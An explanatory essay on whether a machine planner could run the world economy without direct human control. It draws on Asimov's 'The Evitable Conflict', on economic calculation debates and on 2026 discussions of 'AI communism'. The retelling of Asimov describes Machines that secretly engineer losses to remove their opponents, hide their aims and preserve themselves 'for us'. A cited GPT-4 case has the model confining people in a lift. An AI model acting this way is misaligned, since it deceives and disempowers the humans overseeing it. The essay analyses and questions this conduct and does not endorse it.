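# Could a machine run the world economy for the good of humanity without direct human control?

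## Asimov's Machines and the question they raise

Every economy needs a way to decide what to produce and who gets it. Markets mostly do this through prices, and governments have sometimes done it with a plan. A *planner* is a machine system that makes these decisions, or sets the terms on which everyone else makes them. The question is whether a planner could run the world economy for the good of humanity if nobody approved its individual decisions or could reverse them.

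People began asking this question soon after the first electronic computers appeared. In December 1948 a Dominican friar, Father Dubarle, reviewed Norbert Wiener's new book *Cybernetics* in the newspaper *Le Monde*, under a headline about a future "machine for governing". Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, calls the idea a dystopia from the birth of computing. In June 1950 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed "The Evitable Conflict", a short story by the American writer Isaac Asimov. Asimov (1950) then made it the last chapter of *I, Robot*, a collection of stories about robots. The machines in the story never rebel and, if its main character is right, never malfunction.

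### The plot

Asimov's story is set in 2052, when a world federation has divided the Earth into four regions. In each region a Machine, an enormous calculating robot, works out what to produce, where to build and how much labour each project needs. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator (roughly a president), credits the Machines with ending unemployment, famine and war. He also thinks they have made the old quarrel over who should own the factories pointless, since any owner would run them as the Machine directs. Owners follow the Machine's directions voluntarily because they know these are the wisest course.

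Then small things start to go wrong, and Byerley consults Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour at U.S. Robots, the company responsible for the Machines. He describes four problems to her, and his inquiries turn up a fifth. Most of the problems involve members of the Society for Humanity, a small movement of powerful people, many of them industrialists, who want to get rid of the Machines.

| Problem | Region | Who lost by it |
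| --- | --- | --- |
| World Steel overproduces by 20,000 long tons | Not stated | The company's directors, five of whom belong to the Society |
| The Mexican Canal falls two months behind after a cave-in | Tropics | Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge and a member |
| Mercury output drops at Almaden, in Spain | Europe | Consolidated Cinnabar, a Northern company with at least one member among the men concerned |
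| A hydroponics works at Tientsin lays off staff | East | A few thousand workers, for a time |
| A more efficient rival bankrupts an iodine plant | East | Rama Vrasayana, who ran the plant and is a member |

Byerley works by elimination. A fault in the Machines seems impossible, because Vincent Silver, the research director at U.S. Robots, tells him that they correct themselves. But Silver also admits that no human could check them. Mathematicians designed an artificial brain, used it to calculate a more complicated one, and repeated the process until, after ten such steps, they had the Machines. When Byerley enters the steel figures again and asks what happened, the Machine replies only that "the matter admits of no explanation."

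It also looks impossible to mislead a Machine with false data. Hiram Mackenzie, who administers the Northern region, explains that a Machine compares each new figure with all its other data. If someone enters an average July temperature for Iowa of 57 degrees Fahrenheit, the Machine returns no answer.

Byerley decides that the only remaining explanation is disobedience: the Machines gave correct directions, and the Society's members deliberately ignored them, accepting some losses of their own to destroy public faith in the system. He plans to outlaw the Society and to bar from executive and technical posts anyone who won't swear that they are not a member.

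Calvin tells him that he will be hampered at every turn. She thinks the Machines are producing these small failures on purpose, not by mistake, and that each failure takes some economic power away from a person who would like to abolish the Machines.

### From the instructions to the errors

Calvin reasons from the Three Laws of Robotics, the rules that Asimov imagined engineers building into every robot's brain. He first set out all three in a 1942 story, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*. In paraphrase:

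1. A robot may not injure a person, or stand by while a person comes to harm.
2. A robot must obey people, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must preserve itself, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

Clarke (1993) pointed out in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* that the Laws allow a robot to refuse an instruction, because they rank preventing harm above obedience. People who give such a robot control may not be able to take it back.

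Calvin first argues that nobody can disobey a Machine in any way that matters. When an executive departs from its directions, the departure becomes part of the data for the next problem. The Machine can then estimate how far and in which direction this executive tends to stray, and it adjusts its next directions so that his usual disobedience brings the result back to the optimum. It needs no notion of defiance to do this, because any planner has to predict what people will do with its directions. It can treat a manager's habit of under-ordering as data, just as it treats the thinning ore in a mine.

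This damages Byerley's theory more than he notices. A Machine might not offset an executive's first act of disobedience, because it would have no history from which to predict it. But if the Machines offset predictable disobedience, sabotage by habitual opponents should not produce the losses seen in the figures. Something else must be causing them, and Calvin explains them by what the Machines are trying to achieve.

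The First Law protects individual human beings, but the Machines work for everyone, and Calvin concludes that for them the rule has become "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm." Some change of this sort seems hard to avoid, because almost any decision about where to put a factory leaves somebody worse off, and a Machine that could never do that could hardly help with the decision. Clarke makes the general point that Asimov's robots often can't act without some risk to a person, so to be of any use they have to judge how much risk to tolerate.

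Calvin derives the rest from the wider rule. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and the most likely cause of future disruption is the destruction of the Machines. The Machines must therefore keep running, and anyone who wants to remove them and has the power to do so must lose that power, with as little harm to that person as possible. Vrasayana becomes an engineer in the rival plant, with less pay and responsibility but no real hardship. She explains the secrecy in the same way. Learning that they no longer direct their own future might make people unhappy, which would be a harm.

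Calvin never needs to assume that the Machines have an *agenda*, meaning a goal of the system's own, such as gaining power, that nobody included in its task. She explains even their self-protection by the First Law, saying that they preserve themselves "for us". Asimov had a separate rule about self-preservation, the Third Law, but Calvin doesn't use it.

A small real case is somewhat similar. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, was given Asimov's Laws and the job of operating a lift while police and health officials patrolled the building. The model concluded that it should shut the doors and lock a couple inside to keep them safe. One conversation with an old model is weak evidence about planners, but it shows that a rule against harm can lead to confinement,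 which the rule never mentions, without any hostile motive in the set-up. The paper attributes this to the ambiguity of rules written in ordinary language, which a system has to interpret before it can follow them.

Asimov later stated the wider rule outright as the Zeroth Law in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). It ranks above the other three laws, so a robot may injure a person when the safety of humanity requires it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds the law already implied in the 1950 story, where the harm to individuals is very slight. As Clarke notes, a roboticist in the novel raises an objection: anyone can see an injury to a particular person, but who could point to "humanity" and see an injury to that?

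### How much of this Calvin knows

Byerley tells Calvin, "You are guessing," and she agrees. No Machine ever confirms her account. The only relevant statement from any of them is a refusal to explain the steel figures, which Calvin takes to mean that an explanation exists and would do harm. Silver had thought the Machine refused either because it lacked the data for a definite answer, which he considered unlikely, or because the First Law prevented it from admitting that any of its answers could hurt someone.

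Most of the other evidence fits both theories. Society members are linked to the problems with steel, the canal and mercury, either as saboteurs, as Byerley thinks, or as the Machines' targets, as Calvin thinks. Two details favour Calvin's theory. Villafranca insisted that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had been different the first time. And the Eastern Machine, whose chief functions include preventing wasteful competition between plants, never warned Vrasayana to modernise before a better plant opened in the same city, Tientsin. But Villafranca had an obvious reason to blame the Machine, and nobody in the story connects the Tientsin layoffs with the Society.

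Careful readers have attributed different motives to the Machines. Clarke writes that they err deliberately so that people will believe them fallible and go on feeling needed. Calvin instead explains the errors as a way to move particular people out of particular jobs.

Byerley is in no position to settle it. He has the original data, the Machine's answer, the actual results and the head of research at his disposal, and he still can't tell sabotage from management. (Calvin also believes that Byerley is himself a robot, in which case the last official with authority over the Machines isn't human either. Asimov leaves that unproved as well.)

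### What the people of 2052 still control

A planner's *objective*, or objective function, is the measure its builders designed it to maximize. For Asimov's Machines it is something like the welfare of humanity. Real proposals tend to use something easier to measure. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) considers an economy with no people in manufacturing or management, and takes its objective to be production weighted by the market prices that humans set. He asks whether a system pursuing that objective automatically might drift away from what people want as the economy evolves.

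*Direct control* is people's power to approve, change or reverse a planner's individual decisions. An *override* is a human decision that departs from or cancels what the planner directed. *Oversight* is people's ability to understand what a system does, notice when it goes wrong and correct it. An official could have the authority to override a planner without understanding it well enough to know when to do so.

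Lawmakers have tried to secure both in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Under *Article 14*, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, the people in charge should be able to interpret a system's output correctly, to "disregard, override or reverse" it in any particular situation, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They should also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations.

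On paper, the people of 2052 keep a good deal of control. The Machines cannot compel anyone, and executives are free to depart from their directions. Lincoln Ngoma, who administers the Tropics, thinks his region could manage without its Machine if it had to, though more slowly. But if Calvin is right, overrides no longer change the outcome, and people had already lost oversight when the Machines' design became too complex for any mathematician to check. People would then control only the objective, in the limited sense that human engineers wrote the First Law and the Machines still act on it, or on their own extension of it.

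People can control a machine planner's objective without controlling its decisions, and vice versa. A government could set the planner's goal carefully and then let it act without approval. It could also approve every shipment of steel while the planner worked towards a goal that nobody had examined. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says humans have lost control if a system fails to operate in line with the objectives they intended, or if they cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. By that definition, Byerley has lost control even if all the Machines' decisions are benign.

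Other accounts of the danger start with the system's goals. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026 as saying that loss of control becomes more likely when a system's goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Asimov's Machines are hard to judge by this standard because their builders intended the good of humanity, but presumably did not intend that humanity should be unable to refuse it.

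### Three questions inside the large one

People who disagree about whether a machine should run the world economy are often answering different questions.

Whether a machine could plan well is a question of competence alone, and Asimov mostly grants that it could. Waste in the Eastern region is less than a tenth of one per cent of turnover, although it was nearer a thousandth of one per cent in the Machine's first years. But he has Mackenzie raise a doubt. Cotton buyers grade a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it, listening to it and touching it with their tongues. They can't say what they are testing for, so nobody can give the Machine the data it would need to replace them.

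A very capable planner could still pursue the wrong goal. McAllester's objective, for instance, would give more weight to the wishes of rich people than to those of poor people, because market prices reflect what buyers can afford. Asimov uses the First Law to make the Machines aim at the human good, but Calvin says that nobody knows what the ultimate good of humanity would involve. It might be a pastoral society with fewer people, complete urbanisation or a rigid caste system, and the Machines would steer towards it, preferably without telling anyone, because people would resist.

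Someone could be satisfied that a machine is competent and has good aims, and still object to it running the economy without human control. Byerley finds the prospect horrible, while Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful. Asimov seems to have sided with Calvin, at least in a later comment that Renstrom quotes in *Isaac Asimov’s Robot Visions Is Truly Visionary*: the robots "win the mastery after all, but only for the good of man." Calvin's closing argument is that humanity never controlled its economic fate, which always depended on the climate, the fortunes of war and social forces that nobody understood. She says the Machines understand those forces, so people are not losing any real say in their future, because they never had one.

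No machine runs the world economy in late 2026. AI systems carry out long software and commercial tasks with little supervision, and Deseret News (2026), in a retelling of Asimov's story, says that AI now helps to manage or set such things as supply chains, fraud detection, grocery prices and rents. The magazine concludes that the economy could no longer run without computers, though they may not run it. Many separate systems do this work for firms and agencies with different aims, and no country has handed its economy over to any one of them.

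## The case that a machine could plan an economy better than markets do

Asimov mostly took his Machines' competence for granted. Economists had been arguing about whether an economy could be planned since the early 1920s, when Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not use its resources sensibly, because factories and machinery would have no real prices if nobody privately bought and sold them. In the best-known reply, published in 1936, the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that planners could find the right prices themselves.

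### Lange's trial and error

Lange wanted planners to set prices by trial and error. Suppose a planning board announces a price for fertiliser. At that price, farms order as much as they want, and state-run factories make as much as is worth making. The board raises the price if orders exceed output and lowers it if fertiliser piles up in warehouses. It keeps adjusting the price until orders match output, at what economists call the market-clearing price.

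The board can find the price at which supply matches demand by watching for shortages and surpluses, without knowing how a factory works or why a farmer wants fertiliser. Suppose that at a price of P dollars a tonne, farms want 100 − P thousand tonnes and factories offer P − 20 thousand. The board starts at $50, and farms order 50,000 tonnes while factories make only 30,000. Seeing a shortage, the board raises the price to $65. Farms now order 35,000 tonnes and factories make 45,000, which leaves a surplus, so the board lowers the price to $60, where both figures are 40,000.

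Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a blog post scornful of central planning, traces this procedure to the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. Walras pictured a market as an auctioneer who calls out prices until supply equals demand everywhere. Lange gave the auctioneer's role to the planning board.

Friedrich Hayek objected in 1945 that the knowledge a planner needs is too scattered, and changes too fast, for any central body to collect. Lange's last answer came out in 1967, after his death. *Max* (Parson, 2020), a thought experiment about an AI planner, describes it as simply stating that computers had made the problem feasible, even easy. *Cina, socialismo e IA contro Occidente* (2026), an opinion piece from the Italian outlet Contropiano, repeats its most famous line, that a computer given the supply and demand equations will solve them in less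 than a second.

Computers alone did not save the planned economies. The IMF (2025) pointed out in its magazine *Finance & Development* that the Soviet Union collapsed just as the computer revolution took off. But Soviet planners mostly dictated quantities instead of following Lange's procedure, so their failure is not a clean test of his idea.

Electricity may be a better example. Streetwise Professor, which holds that Lange lost the argument, says that power markets have come to resemble what he proposed. A central operator collects offers from generators and bids from buyers, for each location and for periods as short as five minutes. It uses an optimisation program to work out which power stations should run, and updates the answer as conditions change. So one authority can compute an allocation for a complicated industry. But the operator doesn't have to discover the generators' costs,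 because they submit their own offers, and electricity is only one product.

### Parson's planner and its limits

Parson imagines a planner, Max, with unlimited computing power and the ability to find the best solution to any well-specified problem. He therefore assumes an answer to the dispute between Lange and Hayek over computation, so his paper is not evidence that real computers are good enough to plan an economy. The paper is useful because it shows which difficulties would remain even if computing were no obstacle.

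He also makes assumptions to keep Max close to the world we know. Goods are still scarce, partly because raw materials are limited and partly because people want things that mark status, which can't be available to everyone. So people still have money and a limited amount to spend. Many still work, and firms still exist, under human or AI managers.

Consumers also still choose for themselves what to buy. Parson dislikes being told what to consume and thinks such choices are too close to basic liberty to give up. He also argues that Max needs information about what people want, and that their free choices may be the only way to get it.

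Parson then considers three ways in which Max could work. In the form he names Quantity Max, it assigns every firm its inputs and a production quota. With unlimited computing power the amounts always match, so this planner would avoid the shortages for which Soviet planning was notorious. Parson rejects it anyway, because computing power doesn't give managers a reason to do their jobs well. They have interests of their own and know things that Max doesn't, and they can meet their quotas while cutting quality, skimming off materials, mistreating workers or polluting a river. Max could give more detailed orders, but then there would be little point in having managers. Putting a separate AI in charge of each firm wouldn't remove the problem, since that AI might also have its own aims and private information.

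Price Max instead sets every price and lets firms decide what to buy and make. A manager who finds a cheaper process or improves a product earns a larger profit, so managers have a reason to make improvements that orders did little to encourage. This is close to Lange's scheme, except that Lange left wages and the prices of final consumer goods to the market.

Price Max has to estimate what markets already reveal. It needs data on resources, technologies and preferences across the whole economy, and it has to suppress black markets, because buyers and sellers will often prefer to set their own price. Even if it does all this perfectly, it mostly ends up with the prices a competitive market would have produced. Parson compares Price Max to the character in a Borges story who independently writes *Don Quixote*.

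He prefers Pigovian Max, a planner that lets buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do now, then adds a tax or subsidy before they commit to the deal. It is named after the English economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed such taxes to deal with *externalities*, the costs and benefits of a transaction that fall on people outside it. The buyer might see the adjustment on a phone or shop display, much like a sales tax, or Max could apply it at each stage of production.

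### A corrective tax in numbers

In the fertiliser market above, trade settles at 40,000 tonnes and $60 a tonne. Suppose each tonne does $20 of damage by washing into rivers. The people downstream neither buy nor sell the fertiliser, so the price doesn't reflect their loss.

Max adds a tax of $20 a tonne. Farms now pay $70 a tonne and factories keep $50. At those prices, farms order the 30,000 tonnes that factories make, so the market still clears.

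| | Without the tax | With a $20 tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farms pay, per tonne | $60 | $70 |
| Factories keep, per tonne | $60 | $50 |
| Tonnes sold | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Damage downstream | $800,000 | $600,000 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $600,000 |

Farms and factories give up 10,000 tonnes of trade. These were the least valuable tonnes: the gap between what a farm would pay and what a factory would accept ran from $20 down to nothing, or $10 on average. They lose $100,000 on those sales, while people downstream avoid $200,000 of damage. The net gain is $100,000. (The tax revenue doesn't enter this sum, because it only moves money from farms and factories to the public.)

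Max doesn't have to measure the damage exactly, either. In this example, any tax below $40 leaves people better off overall than no tax. At $40 the gain disappears, and above that the lost trade outweighs the avoided damage.

Governments already tax a few harmful products. Max could adjust the price of every product with a large side effect, and revise each adjustment as the evidence changed. Parson's examples include higher prices for fossil fuels and water, and higher pay for teachers, nurses and social workers, since he thinks markets undervalue what they do for everyone else. If a tax would close factories too abruptly, Max could phase it in.

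Max could also deal with monopoly. A company that dominates its market can charge more than it would under competition, and companies put a lot of effort into gaining that position. If Max took away the excess profit, that effort would no longer be profitable. Patents are harder because the law grants those monopolies to reward invention. Parson suggests that Max could reward inventors with prizes, or with a bonus each time somebody uses their work.

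This seems to me the strongest version of the case for planning, because the machine would replace so little of what markets do. Markets still produce most of the information, and the planner works on costs that markets are known to leave out. But people who know a correction is coming may quote false prices, and Max would then have to make its own estimates. Parson also assumes that better sensors and penalties for lying would get Max enough of people's *tacit knowledge*, the things they know from practice and can't fully put into words. He admits others may dispute this.

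Pigovian Max only adjusts prices, but it could still control nearly everything, because a high enough tax works as a prohibition. If it calculated a separate adjustment for every transaction, it could charge poor buyers less and pay poor sellers more. It could also raise tax revenue without discouraging any trade. If a farm would pay up to $90 a tonne and a factory would accept $50, Max could take part of the $40 difference and the sale would still go ahead. But Max could also make life expensive for people with unpopular beliefs or bad manners. Parson fears that the precision that makes the planner attractive could lead to "individualized tyranny". Whether Max would use its power this way depends on its objective.

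### When central control pays

Parson leaves managers in charge of their firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask when it would be more efficient for a central office to take over. In one of their examples, a chain of cafés, each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but nobody can write that effort into a contract. She will try harder if she expects a larger share of the gains when she and headquarters later divide them. A manager who owns her café can bargain strongly because she could run it alone.

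The result depends on two numbers. Lambda (λ) measures the gain from coordination, which is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. Alpha (α) measures independence, which is the fraction of the value of her effort with headquarters that she could achieve alone, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party according to what it adds, on average, to the groups it might join. Part of the manager's reward comes from all the parties working together, and this part is the same whoever owns the cafés. Only the rest matters for the comparison. Take the value of her extra effort with headquarters and one café as 1:

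- If headquarters owns both cafés, the rest of her incentive is λ/6.
- If she owns her café, it is 1/6 + α/2, where the second term reflects what she could do alone.

Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is larger than 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying both sides by six gives the condition in the paper:

λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could achieve a fifth of the value alone, α is 0.2 and the threshold is 1.6, so central control does better if coordination makes her effort more than 60 per cent more valuable. Any gain from coordination is enough if she could achieve nothing alone, but it has to make her effort more than four times as valuable if she could achieve everything alone.

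The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Headquarters also invests effort, and it always has a stronger incentive to do so when it owns the cafés. Central control can therefore do better even below the threshold if headquarters' contribution is valuable enough.

All of this assumes that the manager's knowledge can move to headquarters. If it can't, a café is useless to headquarters without her, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that local ownership is always better. They think AI is making such knowledge easier to move by learning from sales records, transcripts and the habits of skilled workers. For example, Walmart's head office can now use its sales data to find a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, which once only a shopkeeper might have known about.

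Headquarters must also be able to use what it learns. For N managers, when headquarters can process the affairs of only K of them, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With two managers and α at 0.2, the threshold is still 1.6 if headquarters can handle both cafés, but it doubles to 3.2 if headquarters can handle only one. The effect is much larger with 100 managers, where the threshold is about 1.2 if headquarters can handle them all and about 12 if it can handle only ten. Human planners were somewhat like the headquarters that can handle only ten, and a machine that could process everything would move the economy towards the lower threshold.

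The model supports central planning less directly than this suggests. It assumes that the managers can't make a deal without headquarters, so it doesn't compare central control with a market in which they trade with each other. It also uses the same λ however many businesses headquarters coordinates, although coordinating a bakery with a steelworks presumably gains less than coordinating two cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local, because signals take time to travel, machines handle rare cases badly, or people want a human judge or doctor. They still conclude that AI able to do all human mental work would centralise decisions significantly, and see growing concentration in American industry as an early sign.

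### Why some people would remove the override

A planner could do everything described so far while ministers kept the power to reverse its decisions. Parson places Max among AI systems that remain under human control. Removing direct control needs a separate argument, based on how politicians use their discretion.

Suppose a fertiliser company could build a cleaner factory that would pay for itself only if the $20 tax lasted ten years. The minister promises that it will. But once the factory is built, she could cut the tax to please farmers before an election, and the company couldn't undo its investment. The company foresees this and doesn't build. Even if the minister is sincere, her promise gives the company little assurance because she can still break it.

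Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, the government announces that it won't pay for flood defences on a flood plain where nobody ought to build. People build there anyway, because they expect the government to protect the houses once they are standing. Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation. A government that has promised stable prices is tempted to allow some inflation to create jobs. Workers and firms come to expect it, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

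Kings had this difficulty long ago. Fair Observer's *The Economist Has Mistaken Incumbents for Markets* recounts how lenders charged English monarchs high interest because a monarch could refuse to repay. After the settlement of 1688, Parliament controlled revenue and the Crown could not override the courts. Lenders could then trust royal promises, so borrowing costs fell.

Discretion also invites favouritism. Fair Observer cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation and run it for their own benefit. A fertiliser company knows what a tax exemption is worth and can pay a lobbyist to get it, while each person downstream loses too little to notice. If no minister can grant exemptions, the lobbyist has nothing to ask for, except perhaps a change in the planner's objective.

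Even well-meant interference could do damage. A planner sets each price based on many others, so a minister who changes one makes the rest slightly wrong. Asimov's Machines could adjust for disobedient executives because their disobedience was predictable, but a minister reacting to the day's news may not be predictable.

Many governments have accepted a limited form of this argument for monetary policy. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, while ministers continued to choose the inflation target. Supporters of an independent planner can propose the same division, with elected politicians choosing the objective and the machine deciding how to pursue it.

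The comparison with central banks fails in some important ways. A central bank has a narrow mandate, and anyone can compare inflation with the target. A planner for the whole economy would have to weigh the interests of farmers against those of people downstream, and one region's against another's, thousands of times a day. Central bankers are also people whom a government can replace, and a legislature can rewrite their mandate. They can reverse a bad decision at their next meeting. Central-bank independence moved direct control from politicians to officials, just as the settlement of 1688 moved it from the Crown to Parliament and the courts, but after both reforms people could still reverse any decision.

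Officials have careers and friends too, so perhaps only a machine could make a fully credible promise. But a planner that nobody could overrule would keep its promise about the flood defences even after people had built houses on the flood plain, and even if the promise had been a mistake.

### The revival of 2026

In August 2026, Martin Sandbu, an economics commentator at the *Financial Times*, argued that AI could make a socialist planned economy possible. In the extract published in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), he complains that almost everyone expects AI to produce a more intense capitalism. He thinks it might instead serve the planned economy that people dreamed of in the twentieth century, which was "never remotely realistic — until now".

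Lange wanted a computer to find prices, but Sandbu goes further and suggests "transcending price information altogether", in a sentence that Streetwise Professor quotes. AI would predict who wants, needs or can produce each thing, and at what cost, better than prices can convey that information. Others had raised similar ideas before. New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* discusses a pro-capitalist book that expected data to replace prices as the main way of organising an economy. Daron Acemoglu, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, raised the possibility in 2023 in Project Syndicate's *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*.

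Sandbu's version is bolder than Parson's and easier to criticize. Streetwise Professor replies that a machine that learns about people from their market transactions would lose its source of information once it replaced them. Pigovian Max avoids much of this problem by leaving the transactions in place.

*The Economist* reported the same month that people in China were discussing "AI communism". Kommersant's *Коммунизм на открытом коде*, a Russian account of that report, describes this as a planned economy run by AI instead of officials. The AI would track purchases and inventories in real time and decide what to produce and how much. Supporters hope to avoid both shortages and gluts, and to soften the unemployment that automation causes. According to Kommersant, drivers in Chinese logistics alone could lose about 10 million jobs.

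Vesti.ru's *ИИ-коммунизм*, another Russian account, says that some of the economists involved have links to state planning. As an example of the old problem, it cites a Soviet plan for 1981–85 that provided for masses of cheap tinned seaweed, which hardly anyone wanted. According to the article, Acemoglu accepts that AI could match supply with demand much faster, but worries that data would be concentrated in the hands of the state or a few monopolies. The article ends by asking whether a machine planner would follow Asimov's laws of robotics.

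China's policy is less radical than the discussion. Contropiano, which thinks China is proving Lange right, cites the country's current five-year plan, which aims to bring AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. A country could meet that target even if every firm used AI to compete against the others. Varoufakis (2026), in *AI Is reviving Chinese Marxist economics*, also reports new confidence among Marxist economists in China, but they mainly hope that cheap, open-source automation will keep wealth in industry and out of property speculation.

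Some Chinese economists draw the opposite conclusion about prices. In DoNews' *价格理论的复归* (2026), Chen Yuyu of Peking University argues that AI makes new things cheaper to produce and try out, which greatly increases the number of things an economy could make. Somebody still has to discover which are worth making, for whom and at what price, and Chen expects prices to matter more for that than before.

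## The case that no machine could know enough to plan

Mises and Hayek, the best-known opponents of planning, belonged to the Austrian school of economics. They and their followers raised four separate objections, which people often treat as one. They argued that a planner would have no prices for machines and materials, that it could not collect what people know about their own work, that some of that knowledge does not exist until firms compete, and that the calculation would be too large for any computer. A faster computer might overcome the last objection without answering the other three.

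### Mises and the missing prices

Mises published his argument in 1920, when the Bolsheviks were winning the Russian civil war. He thought people could judge how much they wanted a coat or a loaf of bread, but he worried about how anyone would value the things used to make such goods.

In one of his examples, a planner can build a railway through a mountain, which needs more steel, or around it, which needs more labour. Engineers can confirm that both routes would work, but they can't tell which is cheaper, because nobody can add tonnes of steel to hours of labour. A private company adds them up in money, and the price it pays for steel reflects what other buyers would give for it. If the state owns all the steel, nobody bids for it, so no price forms. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) quotes his verdict that a planned economy would be "groping in the dark".

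Cottrell and Cockshott, who defend socialist planning, reply that hours of labour can do the job of money. The labour in a product is the work done directly on it plus the labour in its inputs:

v_i = l_i + a_i1·v_1 + a_i2·v_2 + … + a_in·v_n

Here v_i is the total labour in one unit of product i, l_i is the direct labour, and a_i1 is the amount of product 1 that goes into it. Suppose a tonne of coal takes 2 hours of direct labour and 0.1 tonnes of steel, while a tonne of steel takes 4 hours and 2 tonnes of coal. Each total depends on the other, so a computer starts with the direct labour alone and keeps putting its estimates back into the formula. The figure for steel goes from 4 hours to 8, then 8.8, then 9.6, and eventually settles at 10, while the figure for coal settles at 3.

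Workers would then buy consumer goods with certificates for the hours they had worked. If coats sold for more hours than it took to make them, the planner would make more coats.

Mises had already objected that labour time leaves out the natural resources used up in production and treats all kinds of work as alike. A more general reply avoids both problems. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, a founder of linear programming, showed that finding the best plan also gives a value to every scarce input, equal to how much more the plan would achieve with one extra unit of it. Economists call these values shadow prices. A planner could use them to choose the railway route even if nobody had ever bought or sold steel.

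So Mises was wrong if he meant that a planner with all the facts still couldn't calculate. His defenders think he meant something else. Lynne Kiesling, in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, distinguishes computation, which processes data, from economic calculation, by which people discover what a thing would be worth in its other uses. She draws on Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, who argued in 2023 that without private owners there would be no profits and losses to show which feasible projects are worthwhile. Shadow prices are only as good as the figures used to compute them, and the planner has to get those figures from somewhere, so this version of Mises's argument depends on Hayek's.

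### What people know where they work

In 1945 Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge, which people can state as general rules, from "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a farmer who knows that one corner of a field drains badly. In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli imagines Sarah, who needs a car to get to work. A planner might know her bank balance and commute, but it would also have to know that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount.

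*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in July 2026, sides with Hayek. It blames the failure of central planning on the nature of productive knowledge, not on a lack of intelligence. It accepts that AI can advance quickly without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden. A shop or a restaurant is different, because the people who run it keep changing their aims and methods. The company sells tools for customising AI, so it has a commercial reason to believe this, though that doesn't make it false.

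Hayek's kind of knowledge has several features that make it hard to collect, and AI helps with some more than others.

Some of the knowledge a planner needs is scattered. Cottrell and Cockshott proposed in 1993 to gather it with cheap computers in every enterprise, each running a spreadsheet of local production conditions. Cockshott argued in *Hayek and planning* (1996) that a planned system would need to transmit much less information than a market, with all its commercial correspondence. That is plausible for figures that a factory already records, but it doesn't help with knowledge that nobody has written down.

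Some of the knowledge a planner needs soon goes out of date. When a machine breaks, or a worker finds a better way to use it, yesterday's data is wrong. But power-grid operators already recompute their schedules every few minutes, so change alone doesn't make planning impossible if the planner gets new data quickly.

Some of the knowledge a planner would need is tacit. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", used driving as an example of a skill that no theory could replace. Cars have since learned to drive themselves, largely from examples. The Cosmos Institute replies that driving is mostly seeing and moving, whereas a bank manager who senses that a borrower is in trouble has to interpret what the borrower means. She draws on years of experience in the same town, and she will suffer if she is wrong.

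This reply proves less than the institute wants. A planner only needs to predict whether the borrower will repay, not understand him as she does, and lenders already make many small loans on a credit score without meeting the applicant. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right that AI makes local knowledge easier to transfer, the set of skills unique to people will keep shrinking. The institute's stronger argument is that somebody chose what went into the training data. A bank may keep the transcript of a meeting and the outcome of the loan but not the handshake or the pauses. A model can't learn from a signal that nobody recorded, and it may not detect when the categories it was given stop fitting the world.

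The hardest knowledge to collect is what people have a reason to hide. Suppose a mine could produce 1,000 tonnes a week, but its manager tells the planner 800 to get an easy quota. A more intelligent planner may catch him more often, but he still gains by lying. Streetwise Professor points out that firms build accounting systems and pay schemes largely to get information out of their own employees, and asks why an AI would find it easy to do this for a whole economy. The same goes for consumers. A shopping history may show which car someone would like, but not how much free time he would give up to earn the money for it.

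A planner can learn what the manager won't tell it by making offers. If it pays more per tonne and the mine's output rises to 1,000, it learns that the mine can produce that much. It can also raise wages and see who works longer. But then it is learning from prices, and it will learn very little from people's choices unless they are free to refuse its offers.

### Knowledge that does not exist yet

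Hayek later made a stronger claim, that competition creates much of the knowledge an economy uses. Until a firm offers a new product at a certain price, nobody knows whether it will sell, so a planner has no such knowledge to collect. Boboc, an economist at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, makes this objection in his reply to the *Financial Times* column about AI and planning.

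Israel Kirzner, a later Austrian economist, added that people can have all the facts and still miss an opportunity. The Cosmos Institute retells his story of a mother who pays a salesman five dollars for a colourful toy that calms her teething child. She then sees that it is only a plastic container of marbles, which she could have put together in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She already knew everything she needed to make one, but it hadn't occurred to her to do it. Kirzner called the ability to notice such opportunities alertness, and thought entrepreneurs supply it.

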